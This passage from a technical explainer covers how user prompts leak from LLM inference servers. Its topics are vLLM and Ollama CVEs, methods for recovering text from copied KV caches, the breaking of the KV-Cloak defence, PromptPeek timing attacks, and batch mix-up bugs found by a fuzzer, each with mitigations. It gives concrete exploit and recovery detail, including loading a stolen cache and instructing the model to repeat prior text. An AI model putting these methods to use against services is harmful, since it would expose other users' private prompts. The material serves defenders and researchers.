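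CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates reports of software flaws, described a very similar problem in Ollama's quantisation code under a second CVE, CVE-2026-5757. VPNCentral's *Hackers Can Abuse Ollama Model Uploads to Leak Sensitive Server Memory* reports that CERT/CC had no patch to recommend when it published its notice on April 22, almost two months after Ollama proposed the fix for Cyera's flaw. The two CVEs may describe the same flaw, but NVD's entry for Cyera's doesn't mention the other. So an operator can't be sure that version 0.17.1 fixes both, and has good reason to block model uploads even after updating.

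### Why a memory address is not yet a leak of content

vLLM's error messages disclosed much less. When a client sent an invalid image to a model that accepts images, the image library PIL produced an error that included the memory address of the object holding the image. vLLM passed this message on to the client. NVD's *CVE-2026-22778* lists versions from 0.8.3 up to, but not including, 0.14.1 as affected.

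An attacker who has an address knows where something is in memory but not what it contains, and needs a second flaw that gives access to memory to read or change anything. The object in this case held only the image that the attacker had sent.

The address can make such a flaw much easier to exploit. Operating systems put a program's data at random addresses each time the program starts, a defence called address space layout randomisation (ASLR). An attacker who can overwrite memory then has to guess where to write, and a wrong guess will often crash the program. According to NVD, the leaked address reduced the possibilities from 4 billion to about 8.

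The software that vLLM used to decode video had a suitable second flaw. Its decoder for JPEG2000, an image format, could write past the end of an array on the heap. An attacker who combined the two flaws could run their own code on the server and look for prompts, weights and KV caches in the engine's memory. An API key wouldn't have prevented this, because the attacker could use /invocations, a path that vLLM's key doesn't protect. According to GitLab's copy of the advisory, the combined attack works only on servers running a video model.

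vLLM's developers fixed the address leak with a function that removes addresses from error messages. On January 9, 2026, they applied it to the part of the server that imitates OpenAI's interface. Six days later they added an interface that imitates Anthropic's, and it returned error messages without using the function. They made the same mistake when they added a token-counting endpoint in March and reorganised the speech interface in May. The security researcher Kai Aizen found five such places in the code of May 26, as OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3408* (2026) describes.

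vLLM did have a general error handler that removed addresses, but it processed only errors that no other code had dealt with. The newer HTTP endpoints caught their own errors and wrote their own replies, so the handler never saw them. The speech interface uses WebSockets, a type of connection that the handler doesn't cover.

NVD's *CVE-2026-54236 Detail* gives 0.23.1rc0 as the first version with the complete fix. OSV's entry rates this second flaw 5.3 out of 10. As with the first, an attacker would need another memory flaw to get any content.

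### Error messages, uploads and updates

Clients rarely need the technical details of an error, so a server can send them a short description and a reference number and keep the full message in a log that only staff can read. vLLM's incomplete fix suggests that developers should filter error messages in one place that every reply passes through, because they may forget to add the filter to a new endpoint. Aizen recommends such a filter, and also a broader search for memory addresses, since vLLM's function recognised only one way of writing them. An operator can add a filter at the proxy without waiting for an update, provided that it also covers WebSocket and streamed replies.

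Ordinary users of a chat service don't need to create, upload or publish models, so an operator of Ollama can limit clients to the text-generation endpoints and reserve /api/create, /api/push and the file-upload endpoint for staff. Staff should also be careful with model files from strangers, because a harmful file works just as well when an employee uploads it. Cyera recommends limiting the server's outgoing connections, which would make it harder to send a stolen file elsewhere.

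Running the model in a separate process protects only the data that stays in that process, and the prompts in Ollama and the inputs and outputs in Triton did not stay there. Operators can reduce what such a leak exposes by starting the server with only the environment variables it needs and by running separate servers for groups of users who shouldn't see each other's data.

They should also keep other programs' files, especially files of hidden states, out of the /dev/shm folder that Triton uses. If Triton had permission to open such a file, a client who knew its name might have been able to open it the same way as the backend's region.

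Because CVEs can arrive late, operators should regularly read their inference engine's release notes and install updates, even when a scanner finds no problems. If an Ollama server was open to the internet before it was updated, Cyera advises replacing every key and password that might have been in its memory. The operator should also look for models that nobody on the staff created and unexplained uploads in the network logs. An unknown model file may contain copied prompts, so the operator should delete it from the server and any backups once the investigation is over.

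## KV caches shared between users or copied off the GPU

Many requests start with the same text, such as a service's instructions or the earlier turns of a conversation. Engines that use prefix caching keep KV caches after replying so that later requests can share them. *The Early Bird Catches the Leak* (2024) identifies this sharing as a way for prompts to leak.

*I Know What You Asked* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes how two engines find text they have already processed. vLLM labels each cache block with a hash, a short fingerprint of all the tokens up to the end of that block, and looks for matching hashes when a new request arrives. SGLang stores caches in a tree that branches where two texts diverge, so it can match them token by token. Both keep old caches until GPU memory runs out, then discard the least recently used ones. On a quiet server, a user's cache could therefore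 stay on the GPU for hours.

Operators also move caches off the GPU, because fetching a cache is often faster than computing it again. When Luo and colleagues ran LLaMA-3.1-8B, computing 1 GB of cache took about 3.4 seconds, while a 100-gigabit network link can carry that much in 0.08 seconds. Their test code was not optimised, so a production engine would narrow the gap, but operators would still have a good reason to store caches in host memory, on disk or in a pool on other machines. When prefill and decoding run on separate machines, every request's cache has to cross the network.

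### The copies one conversation can leave

The table shows the copies that a service could create if it used all of these methods without encryption.

| Copy | How long it lasts | Who could read it |
|---|---|---|
| GPU memory on the prefill machine | Until the engine reuses the space | Anyone who controls the engine or obtains a full GPU core dump |
| Network traffic to the decoding machine | A fraction of a second | Anyone who can observe traffic between the machines |
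| GPU memory on the decoding machine | Until the engine reuses the space | The same people as on the prefill machine |
| Host memory | Until the engine discards it or the machine restarts | The machine's administrators |
| Local disk | Until someone deletes it | Administrators, accounts with permission to open the file, and anyone who gets the disk or a backup |
| Remote pool | Depends on the pool's settings | The pool's operators and any program that the pool lets in |

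The decoding machine's copy covers both the prompt and the reply, because the engine adds keys and values for each token it generates. An operator who promises to delete a conversation has to delete all these copies as well as the text.

### Recovering text from a copied cache

Luo and colleagues studied what someone could learn from such a copy. In their threat model, the attacker is the company that runs the inference service, and it has the model's weights. The service uses confidential computing, so the company can't watch the model's calculations in the GPU's registers. But the engine stores KV caches outside the protected hardware to save time and space, and the company can read them there. This was a laboratory study with public datasets, and it doesn't show that any company has read its customers' caches this way.

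They tried three ways of recovering the text. The first, which they call inversion (a narrower use of the word than ours so far), solves the layer's equations backwards. Ignoring position, a layer computes a token's value vector as v = xW, where x is the token's input vector and W is a weight matrix. If W is square and invertible, the attacker can calculate x = vW⁻¹. In the first layer, x comes directly from the token's embedding, so the attacker can look it up in the vocabulary. In deeper layers, x also contains information from earlier tokens, so the lookup fails.

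Most newer models also make W rectangular to save memory. In Qwen3-8B, x has 4,096 numbers, while the key and the value have 1,024 each. The attacker has 2,048 equations for 4,096 unknowns, so many different inputs would produce the same key and value.

The second method, the collision attack, matches candidate tokens to cache entries in the same way as for hidden states. Luo and colleagues test likely tokens first, in batches of 256, and accept a token if the distance between its cache entry and the copied one is more than three standard deviations below the batch average.

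A wrong token passes this test by chance about 0.13% of the time. If the correct token is 64th in the list, the attacker has to reject 63 wrong ones first, which works about 92% of the time (0.99865⁶³). Over 50 such tokens, the chance of making no mistake falls to about 1.4%. In a version of the attack that Luo and colleagues call Collision+, the attacker can choose a better threshold by running their own texts through the service and looking at the resulting caches.

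In the third method, injection, the attacker loads the copied cache into the model and gets it to reveal the text by adding an instruction to repeat what came before. This takes only one run but needs the cache from every layer, while matching needs only one layer.

Luo and colleagues tested all three on 1,000 real chatbot conversations. The table gives ROUGE-L scores, where 1 means identical wording. Scores separated by slashes are for the first, middle and last layers.

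| Target model | Inversion, first layer | Collision | Collision+ | Injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 1.00 | 0.50 / 0.56 / 0.44 | 1.00 / 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.69 |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 0.99 | 0.71 / 0.62 / 0.68 | 0.99 / 0.99 / 0.99 | 0.32 |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.00 | 0.73 / 0.46 / 0.62 | 0.99 / 0.99 / 0.99 | 0.32 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 0.00 | 0.83 / 0.44 / 0.56 | 0.99 / 0.99 / 0.99 | 0.45 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.19 | 0.84 / 0.36 / 0.58 | 1.00 / 0.98 / 1.00 | 0.29 |
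| LLaMA-3.1-8B-Distilled, attacked with the base model's weights | 0.00 | 0.63 / 0.23 / 0.41 | 0.87 / 0.12 / 0.48 | 0.42 |
| LLaMA-2-7B, attacked with LLaMA-7B's weights | 0.04 | 0.01 / 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.05 / 0.02 / 0.02 | 0.02 |

With the exact weights and a good threshold, the attacker recovered nearly all of the text from any of the tested layers. On LLaMA-3.2-1B, the basic collision attack took about 5 seconds per text and layer, or 2.2 seconds when it tried only the most likely eighth of the vocabulary.

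Luo and colleagues also call the attack highly effective against a fine-tuned model when the attacker has only the base model. Their scores support this for the first layer but much less for the middle one, where the better threshold made the result worse. An attacker with a full cache would use the first layer. The weights of an unrelated model were useless to the attacker, even when that model was the same size and from the same developer.

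### KV-Cloak, a defence that scrambles the cache

Luo and colleagues designed KV-Cloak to protect caches that leave trusted hardware. It works on one cache block at a time, usually 16 tokens. If K is the block's table of keys, with one row per token, KV-Cloak stores

K′ = S P (K + A) M.

The matrix A adds very large numbers at certain positions as a marker. P shuffles the rows into a new random order for each block. S then mixes the rows together, and M mixes the numbers within each row. S, A and M are secret and stay the same from block to block. KV-Cloak treats the values the same way.

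To use the block, the engine reverses the mixing, finds the marker, and subtracts it. It can leave the rows shuffled because attention adds up contributions from all tokens regardless of their order in memory, and each key already includes its token's position in the text. The engine therefore doesn't need to store the shuffle.

KV-Cloak reduced every attack's ROUGE-L score to below 0.07 on the three models in the main comparison. It didn't change any of the six tested models' scores on MMLU, a general knowledge benchmark, and changed their reading-comprehension scores by at most 0.006. When Luo and colleagues instead added random noise to the cache, LLaMA-3.1-8B's MMLU score fell from 0.668 to 0.283. Collision+ still recovered almost all the text from LLaMA-3.2-1B with a similar amount of noise.

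KV-Cloak added 15.4 milliseconds per gigabyte, or 0.45% of the time needed to compute the cache. The overhead is low partly because M is built into the model's weights in advance. AES encryption took 3,021 milliseconds per gigabyte in the same test, almost as long as computing the cache again. But the test probably overstates how slow encryption has to be, because that is only about a third of a gigabyte per second, and processors with built-in AES instructions can usually encrypt much faster.

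### How a repeated word defeated KV-Cloak

Luo and colleagues argued that an attacker couldn't work out KV-Cloak's secrets because a block of 16 rows has 16!, or about 21 trillion, possible orders. Yi and colleagues showed that an attacker who chooses the text can reduce that number to 16.

As with the shuffled hidden states, the attacker sends a prompt that repeats one token. A first-layer value vector depends only on its token, so all 16 rows of a block are the same and only the marker moves.

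Suppose a block has three rows, each containing the number 5, and the marker adds 100 to one of them. Three rows have six possible orders, but the attacker can see only three results: (105, 5, 5), (5, 105, 5) and (5, 5, 105). Subtracting the second from the first cancels the repeated 5 and gives (100, −100, 0), which depends only on the marker.

KV-Cloak disguises these results with the secret matrices S and M, but the differences between the results still reveal the marker and S. The attacker knows which token they sent, so they can then calculate M. Luo and colleagues added the marker partly to stop repeated text from weakening the shuffle, but the attacker can measure the marker itself.

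The attacker needs to see the marker in all 16 positions, which takes about 54 blocks on average. In 100 trials on the small model Qwen2.5-0.5B, a 512-token prompt never provided enough blocks, a 1,024-token prompt did in 60 trials, and a 2,048-token prompt always did.

With the secrets, the attacker can unscramble other users' blocks and look up each row in a table of first-layer value vectors made from the public model. Yi and colleagues tested this on 3,000 real user prompts and eleven models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. They recovered every token in every complete block, as well as all the tokens from KV-Cloak-protected caches produced by a running vLLM engine.

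The shuffle still hid the order of the tokens within each block. Yi and colleagues used a language model to guess the order, which put 28.6% of tokens in the right position and recovered only 1 of 602 prompts exactly. The guessed texts were very similar in meaning to the originals, with an average score of 0.947 on a scale where 1 is identical. Most of that similarity came from knowing which tokens were in each block, since putting them in random order within the block already scored 0.817.

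Recovered tokens can be enough to identify a secret in a request. In a test on 100 invented requests, each containing a password, card number or similar value, the attacker knew the surrounding text and had a list of 100 candidates. Using the recovered tokens, the attacker identified the right candidate 97.5% of the time. This doesn't show that an attacker could recover an unknown password without such a list.

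The attack also requires KV-Cloak to process the attacker's and victim's prompts with the same secrets. The published code creates S, M and the marker when it first runs and then reuses them. When Yi and colleagues replaced the secrets after learning the old ones, recovery fell from 100% to 0.4%. Giving each tenant separate secrets would therefore stop one tenant from using this attack on another, but it would not stop an operator who can submit prompts under the victim's secrets. KV-Cloak's developers confirmed the flaw on November 17, 2026.

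Yi and colleagues also found that KV-Cloak was less exact than its benchmark scores suggested. They checked whether the model predicted the same next token, with nearly the same scores, after KV-Cloak protected and restored a cache. With 32-bit numbers, 65% of the checks passed, and most failures involved blocks that mixed real text with padding. With 16-bit numbers, which most servers use, fewer than 1% passed. Small changes in token scores often leave a multiple-choice answer unchanged, which may be why the benchmarks didn't show the problem.

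Their own proposal, VeilKV, encrypts the stored bytes with AES and detects changes to them. It stores a public opening once and ties the rest of each cache to its owner. In their tests, it rejected all 493,640 attempts to alter a cache or use it under the wrong identity. It was slower than KV-Cloak, which stays on the GPU, and it has to move the cache to the CPU to encrypt it. For prompts of 32 to 767 tokens on Llama-3.1-8B, VeilKV typically took 103 to 555 milliseconds to encrypt a cache and 37 to 494 to restore it. KV-Cloak took about 33 and 51 milliseconds.

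An operator can use standard tools to encrypt a cache on disk or in a remote pool, and the delay from encryption matters less there because no user is waiting for the engine to write the file. Encryption is harder for a cache that the engine needs immediately, such as one being sent to a decoding machine.

### Caches on the network

According to vLLM's security guide, traffic between servers is insecure by default because vLLM uses PyTorch's communication tools, whose developers left out access checks for speed. These tools send messages unencrypted and accept connections from anywhere. Where a company's rules require encryption, vLLM's developers tell operators to add it outside vLLM, for instance with IPsec, which encrypts traffic between machines. An isolated network limits who can reach the traffic, but anyone who can reach unencrypted traffic can still read it.

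Someone who recorded a transfer would get whole cache blocks. Having a machine on the same network isn't always enough to record one, because modern switches normally send traffic only to the intended machine.

CVE-2025-47277 was a flaw in PyNcclPipe, one of vLLM's tools for transferring KV caches. Operators could give it the address of a private network, expecting it to accept connections only there. But PyTorch's TCPStore, the service the machines use to find each other, listens on every network by design. Tenable's *CVE-2025-47277* explains that only the connecting side used the address. A server attached to both a private and a public network therefore exposed the service on both.

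*CVE-2025-47277* (2025), a record from Spain's cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, lists the flaw as published on May 20, 2025. It lists vLLM versions 0.6.5 to 0.8.4 as affected, but only when they use PyNcclPipe with V0, the older of vLLM's two engines. Version 0.8.5 makes the service listen only on the chosen network.

Red Hat's *CVE-2025-47277* describes the result as unauthorised access to KV caches. Red Hat's fuller bulletin, *RHSB-2025-001 vLLM Distributed KV cache features* (2025), warns that an attacker could run any command on the server. Someone with that control could also read the server's caches, prompts and weights. The attack was possible because PyNcclPipe also accepted control messages, which vLLM unpacked with pickle, a Python format that can run code as it loads.

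The CVE programme's website gives the flaw a severity of 9.8 out of 10, while Red Hat gives it 7.5 because exploiting it requires access to a nearby network and an unusual configuration. Red Hat doesn't report any attacks and advises against using the V0 engine's cache transfers in production.

If servers transfer KV caches unencrypted, an observer on the route between them can copy those caches. CVE-2025-47277 could have given control of the whole server to any attacker who could connect to it.

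### Detecting that someone else's cache exists

An ordinary customer can't read another customer's cache, but may be able to tell whether the engine reused it. An unusually fast reply may mean that someone recently sent a prompt with the same opening. The customer learns only whether a guess was right, but can still uncover a prompt with enough good guesses.

The difference is easier to notice when the match is longer. At the speed Luo and colleagues measured for LLaMA-3.1-8B, reusing 2,000 tokens would save about 0.9 seconds. Reusing one 16-token block would save about 7 milliseconds. Ordinary variation in network delay could easily hide a saving that small, so an attacker would have to repeat the measurement many times.

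Wu and colleagues avoided this problem by observing the order of replies. When several requests are waiting, SGLang can serve the ones with the longest match in the cache first. In their attack, PromptPeek, the attacker sends several guesses for the next token and sees which one the engine serves before the others. The attacker then adds that token to the guessed text and repeats the process for the next token. This requires only an ordinary account and the model's tokenizer, which most developers publish.

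They tested PromptPeek on a simulated service running Llama2-13B on one GPU:

| What the attacker already knew | What they recovered | Average success rate |
|---|---|---|
| The template around the user's input | The input, in full or in part | 99% |
| The input | The template | 98% |
| Nothing | The prompt | 95% |

The 99% figure includes inputs that were only partly recovered. But an attacker who knew the template of a health application needed only 60 requests to find a user's gender, age, weight and height.

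The PromptPeek attack has to finish before the engine discards the victim's cache. Wu and colleagues estimate that a cache takes roughly 1 MB per token, so the roughly 50 GB left after loading the model's weights would hold about 50,000 tokens. Other users' requests and the attacker's own guesses fill this space, so the attack should work best on a server with plenty of memory and few users.

Luo and colleagues doubt that such attacks are practical against vLLM, because it only reuses whole blocks. An attacker would have to guess 16 tokens at once, and a vocabulary of 100,000 gives 10⁸⁰ possibilities. This is a good argument when the attacker knows nothing about the text, but much weaker when they know the template. If a block contains 15 known tokens and someone's age, about a hundred guesses are enough.

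Wu and colleagues, three of whom work at ByteDance, reported their findings to SGLang's developers, OpenAI, Anthropic and ByteDance. By the time the paper came out, ByteDance had acknowledged the problem and the researchers were discussing changes with SGLang's developers.

### Which commercial services shared caches

PromptPeek is a laboratory result, but there is also evidence from real services. *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 providers in late 2024 by comparing reply times for new and repeated prompts, then running the test again with different accounts. It found prompt caching at eight providers, seven of which shared caches between users.

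The researchers used their own accounts and prompts, so they showed that customers could detect each other's caches but didn't recover anyone's text. They told the providers before publishing, and at least five made changes, such as ending cache sharing between organisations or documenting their caching.

Even if a provider separates caches by account, customers who reach it through another company can still share a cache. Many applications use a gateway, a service that forwards requests to several providers, and a gateway may send all its customers' requests through one account. According to a summary by Promptfoo, a company that tests AI software for security flaws, the study *KeyPooling* set up five gateway configurations that deliberately pooled customers and found that customers reused each other's caches in all five.

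### Separate caches and selective sharing

An operator can stop tenants from detecting each other's caches by giving each tenant a different cache key. For example, vLLM lets a request include a secret value called a cache salt, which vLLM mixes into the hash of the first block. Every later hash depends on the first, so requests with different salts never share cached blocks, even if their text is identical. This removes both the time difference and the change in order that PromptPeek uses.

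The operator's proxy should set the salt based on the customer's login and discard any salt the customer sends. A gateway has to do this for each of its own customers, because the provider sees only the gateway's account. If employees of a company share one salt, they can still detect each other's prompts.

Separate caches use more memory than a shared cache when tenants have text in common. For Qwen3-8B, the cache for 2,000 tokens of instructions takes 281 MiB. If 100 tenants use the same instructions, separate copies take 27.5 GiB, and the engine has to compute the cache 100 times. If the tenants have little text in common, separate caches add almost no memory use or computation.

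Sharing only the cache entries that aren't sensitive avoids some of the slowdown caused by isolating every user. According to Promptfoo, SafeKV labels each cache entry safe or sensitive when it creates it, and its first check looks for patterns such as email addresses and phone numbers. Chu, Lin and colleagues (2025), who built SafeKV, report in *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference* that it handled up to 2.66 times as many requests as a server that isolated every user, and shortened the wait for the first token by up to 41%. These are the largest gains they measured, so many services would lose less performance by isolating their users. The figures also come from laboratory tests, as is common in this field. In their review of hosted-model security, Zhou and colleagues found that researchers test defences on production services less than half as often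 as they test attacks.

Automatically separating private text from text that is safe to share will produce mistakes. Pattern matching can find a phone number, but not a sentence about an illness or an unreleased product. An operator usually knows which text it wrote, so it can share the cache for its own instructions and keep everything after them private, as VeilKV does. An attacker who detects that the instructions are cached learns only that the service has used them.

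Separate keys and selective sharing prevent the engine from reusing one tenant's cache for another, but someone who copies the cache from a disk or a network link can still recover the text. An operator that moves caches off the GPU therefore also has to encrypt them, limit who can open them and delete them after a set time.

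## Requests mixed up inside one engine

An engine can mix up users' data by mistake, because it keeps everyone's activations in the same memory and relies on its own records to tell them apart. If a record is wrong, a user who did nothing unusual may get a reply based on a stranger's prompt. This differs from prefix caching, which shares KV caches between users on purpose.

### How one engine serves many users

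Serving one request at a time wastes most of a GPU's capacity, because the GPU has to read all the model's weights to produce a single token. With 32 requests in a batch, it can read the weights once and produce 32 tokens. But if the batch stayed fixed until every request had finished, someone expecting a ten-token reply could have to wait for a thousand-token one to finish. Continuous batching avoids this by letting requests join or leave after each pass through the model.

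During a pass, the engine puts the tokens of all the requests into one array, with a row for each token. If Anna has just sent a 100-token prompt while Ben and Carl are each waiting for their next token, the array has 102 rows. Matrix multiplication treats every row the same way, whichever request it belongs to, but in attention each token should use only the keys and values of its own request.

The engine finds each request's cache blocks through a block table, which lists them in the order of the request's text. When a request ends, the engine usually frees its blocks without clearing them, because the next request will write over the old contents.

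However, the new request may not fill its last block. If it has written ten tokens to a 16-token block, the other six positions can still hold a previous user's keys and values. The attention code skips those positions only because the engine passes it the request's length.

### Two requests and one wrong entry

Suppose each block holds four tokens and each word is one token. Anna and Ben both ask for a summary, and the engine stores their prompts in four blocks:

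| Request | First block | Second block |
|---|---|---|
| Anna | Block 7: "Summarise this note: my" | Block 2: "biopsy result was positive" |
| Ben | Block 4: "Summarise this note: our" | Block 9: "meeting moved to Friday" |

A bug then changes Ben's second entry from 9 to 2. While the model writes Ben's reply, it reads blocks 4 and 2.

Suppose one attention head favors the end of the note, giving the last word a score of 3 and the other seven words a score of 0. The last word then gets e³ / (e³ + 7), or about 74%, of the attention. That word is "Friday" if the engine uses the correct table, but if it uses the wrong one, the word is "positive" and Ben's reply may tell him about a biopsy.

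The model would not detect the error. Anna's and Ben's second blocks come from the same position in their texts, so even the position information in the keys fits. In a real engine, the output could also blend the two notes or be nonsense. If the error happened before the engine stored Ben's second block, Ben's note would overwrite Anna's and her reply might mention his meeting.

A similar error could expose more in models with a recurrent state, because a single wrong index would give Ben the state that summarizes Anna's whole conversation.

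### Why isolation between processes doesn't help

Anna's and Ben's blocks belong to the same process, so separate address spaces don't keep them apart. A MIG partition doesn't help either, because the whole pool is inside it.

Memory outside the KV cache has the same weakness. vLLM and SGLang use PyTorch, which gets large regions of memory from the GPU driver and divides them into arrays. When the engine frees an array, PyTorch normally keeps the memory and reuses it for a later array without clearing it. A programmer can request an array of zeros, but an uncleared array is faster to create and equally safe if the program fills it completely before reading it.

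vLLM didn't always do so when it converted weights from GGUF files. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3403* (2026) describes four functions that reserved uncleared arrays for their results but handled array sizes as 32-bit numbers. A matrix of 65,536 × 65,536 has 2³² entries, and a 32-bit count of them wraps around to zero. The GPU code would then leave the array unfilled, and the model would calculate with whatever was already there, possibly activations from other users' requests.

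To exploit this flaw, an attacker would have to get the operator to load a specially made model file. The old data would reach users only through its effect on the model's calculations. The flaw affects vLLM versions 0.5.5 to 0.23.0.

A flaw in the code that processes batches could leak data more directly. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-73558* (2026), one GPU function found each token's input by multiplying its row number by the length of a row. If the product was too large, the function could read another user's row, and one user could receive part or all of another's result from the same batch.

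For example, suppose each row has 32,768 numbers and the product wraps around at 2³². Row 131,072 should start at position 2³², but the function would go back to position 0 and read the first row in the batch. Few servers process that many tokens in one pass, and OSV rates the attack as difficult. Its entry reports no leak from a real service. Version 0.27.0 fixes the flaw.

### How GRIEF searches for mix-ups

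A test that sends one request at a time would miss errors that depend on several requests overlapping. *Continuous Discovery of Vulnerabilities in LLM Serving Systems with Fuzzing* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents GRIEF, a fuzzer that looks for such errors by trying many varied inputs.

Each of GRIEF's inputs is a timed list of events, such as sending a request, cancelling it or disconnecting. GRIEF changes the timing, adds and removes events, and combines parts of different lists. It might fill the cache and then send a burst of large requests to force the engine to reuse cache blocks. It monitors the engine's response times and memory use to decide which lists to develop further.

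GRIEF tests for crashes, stalls, very slow replies, corrupted text and cache memory that the engine fails to recover. To detect corrupted text, it sends the same prompt under different traffic and compares the replies.

Getting a different reply to the same prompt doesn't prove that the engine mixed up two requests. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) explains that batch size affects the order in which the GPU adds numbers, which affects rounding. In one common 16-bit format, 2,048 + 1 rounds back to 2,048, so adding 1 twice leaves the total unchanged, while adding the two ones first gives 2,050. Such differences can change a reply even if the engine always picks the most likely token.

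GRIEF therefore reruns a suspicious case and finds the first token that differs. If the second run gives the two tokens probabilities of 51% and 49%, rounding could easily have changed the choice, and GRIEF should dismiss the case. If the probabilities are 95% and 0.1%, GRIEF would treat it as a likely bug. For some features, GRIEF can also track individual cache blocks and detect suspicious reuse before any text changes.

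Zhao and colleagues ran GRIEF on vLLM and SGLang for eight hours each, using a model with half a billion parameters. Their paper reports 15 flaws, of which developers had confirmed ten and two had CVEs, although its breakdown by type adds up to only 13:

| Type of flaw | vLLM | SGLang | Confirmed | Effect on other users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted state or failed isolation | 5 | 2 | 7 | Changed replies |
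| Severe slowdown | 2 | 2 | 2 | Long delays or no reply |
| Crash or hang | 1 | 1 | 1 | Loss of service |

The totals later rose to 16 flaws, ten of them confirmed, and four CVEs, according to Brachfeld (2026), who described the project for the University of Maryland in July.

### Which of GRIEF's flaws crossed between users

All three types let one user's requests affect another's, but only corrupted state or failed isolation could put one user's data in another's reply. Zhao and colleagues studied one such flaw in vLLM, CVE-2026-7141, by giving Qwen3-8B maths problems. They ran each problem alone, alongside an ordinary request, and alongside a request designed to trigger the flaw.

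The trigger made the model give fluent but wrong answers. In one problem, a woman receives 24, 48 and 15 baby outfits. The model gave the correct total of 87 when it ran alone. With the trigger present, it left out the first 24 and answered 63 in all ten trials.

The paper says this kind of flaw can copy a value from another request, but its tests don't show private text leaking. The researchers tried three triggers with unrelated text, and the affected replies were identical each time. If text from the triggers had leaked into the replies, the replies should have differed.

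It is also unclear whether vLLM used the wrong memory. GCVE (2026), a public database of CVE records, lists the flaw as disputed in an entry updated on August 25. The entry quotes a third party who suggests that vLLM only grouped the requests differently, which changed the rounding. The identical replies would fit this explanation if the three triggers produced batches of the same shape.

The failed patch also weakens the case for a memory error. SentinelOne's *CVE-2026-7141* describes a change that would make vLLM clear cache blocks for ordinary attention models as well. SentinelOne says the change fixed the flaw, but GCVE's entry says it didn't. If leftover data in those blocks had caused the wrong answers, clearing it should have helped.

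On the other hand, an ordinary request running at the same time didn't change the answers. That makes rounding less likely but doesn't rule it out, because the ordinary request may have produced a batch of a different shape. Researchers could test for rounding errors with a vLLM setting that makes results independent of the batch. If the wrong answers continued with the setting on, batch rounding couldn't explain them.

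Brachfeld writes that one user's private prompt sometimes appeared in another user's session. That would be much more serious than a changed answer, but Zhao and colleagues' paper doesn't include an example, so the published evidence for leaked prompts is weaker than the evidence for changed answers.

The slowdown that Zhao and colleagues studied was severe but revealed no text. With eight clients using a vLLM server, the typical wait for a first token was 12 milliseconds. An attacker then sent the same valid request repeatedly, with no more than one in progress at a time. Over the next 47 minutes, only 16 of the other clients' requests received a first token, typically after 19 seconds. Service returned to normal when the attacker stopped.

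The crash affected SGLang servers that use LoRA adapters, small sets of extra weights that customise a model. GRIEF found it within about two minutes. A particular mixture of valid requests caused a mismatch between SGLang's record of active adapters and the adapters it had loaded. An internal check detected this and stopped the server, so every user lost service.

Red Hat's *Bug 2497515 (CVE-2026-54234)* (2026) describes another flaw that takes several valid requests to trigger, this time in vLLM's speculative decoding. The flaw can make the service unavailable, and vLLM 0.24.0 fixes it.

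### Hidden states attached to the wrong request

An engine can return the wrong data to a user even when its KV cache is correct. In 2025, fuvty reported in *[Bug] Hidden states is not correctly acquired for batched processing* that SGLang could return the wrong hidden states when it processed requests in a batch. Dutch-voyage linked the problem to prefix caching and proposed an indexing fix.

Such an error could give one user another user's hidden states. Suppose Anna's prompt has six tokens, four of them already cached, and Ben's has three new ones. SGLang computes two hidden states for Anna and three for Ben, and puts all five in one array. It should give Anna the first two and Ben the rest. If it uses the full length of Anna's prompt instead, the first six entries go to her. The array has only five, so she gets all of them and Ben gets none.

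Ben's text would never appear in Anna's reply, but if the model were open-weight, she could recover his prompt from the three vectors by matching. This could happen only on a server with hidden-state output turned on. Both developers described the problem as an ordinary bug, not as a leak from a public service.

fuvty's report was still open in late May 2025, and Dutch-voyage's correction was still waiting for approval in mid-July. Anyone who relies on this feature should therefore test the version they run, using batches that mix new prompts with partly cached ones.

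### Detecting mix-ups

SGLang has a check called the KV-cache canary, which is off by default. In software, a canary is a known value that a program checks for unexpected changes. In one mode, SGLang's canary logs mismatches while the server keeps running, and SGLang's developers describe this mode as safe for production. In another, meant for automated tests, the first mismatch stops the server.

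By default, the canary doesn't check the stored keys and values themselves. An operator can set it to check either the first 16 bytes of each cache slot or the whole slot. In Qwen3-8B, one token's key in one layer takes 2,048 bytes, so the shorter check would cover less than 1% of it. The operator can also schedule a sweep of the whole pool after a chosen number of passes.

Even a full check of the cache would probably miss some mix-ups. In CVE-2026-73558 and the hidden-state bug, the cache could be correct while the engine took the wrong row from another array.

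Operators can test for these errors by sending overlapping requests through the whole service. They can put a different random phrase in each test user's prompt and search the other users' replies for it. They can also send the same prompt alone and in a busy batch, then compare the replies. SGLang and vLLM both have settings that reduce differences caused by batching, so any difference that remains with them on is more likely to be an error.

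The tests should use the same features as the real service, including prefix caching, adapters and request cancellation, and operators should repeat them after each update. But Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that a fuzzer can't prove that an engine has no bugs.

### Clearing memory and separating tenants

An engine could clear each cache block before giving it to another request. For Qwen3-8B, the blocks for an 8,192-token prompt take up about 1.2 GB. An NVIDIA H100 can write to its main memory at roughly 3.35 TB per second at best, so clearing those blocks would take at least 0.36 milliseconds. Starting the clearing operations would add to that time, and the engine might also have to delay other work.

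The overhead of clearing blocks seems acceptable for most services, but clearing protects only against leftover data. In the example of Anna and Ben, block 2 was still in use, so the engine would not have cleared it. The engine also can't clear blocks that prefix caching is keeping for later requests.

For other arrays, engine developers can use cleared memory wherever a calculation might not fill the whole array. They can also use 64-bit numbers for sizes and positions, which would prevent the overflows in PYSEC-2026-3403 and CVE-2026-73558.

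An operator can protect sensitive tenants more fully by giving each one a separate engine. Their requests then never share a batch, a block table or a PyTorch memory pool, so a wrong block number can't point to another tenant's cache. If the engines share a GPU, the operator still has to consider that one process might read data the previous one left in on-chip memory.

Separate engines use more GPU memory than a shared one because each needs its own copy of the weights. Five copies of Qwen3-8B would take about 80 GB, which would fill a large GPU before any engine had stored a KV cache. Each engine would also have fewer requests to batch together. An operator might reserve separate engines for customers with medical or legal data, for example, and let other customers share one. As with cache salts, the proxy should choose the engine based on the customer's login.

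## LeftoverLocals: data left in GPU memory between processes

Two engines running as separate processes on one GPU still use the same physical memory at different times, so one may read data the other left behind.

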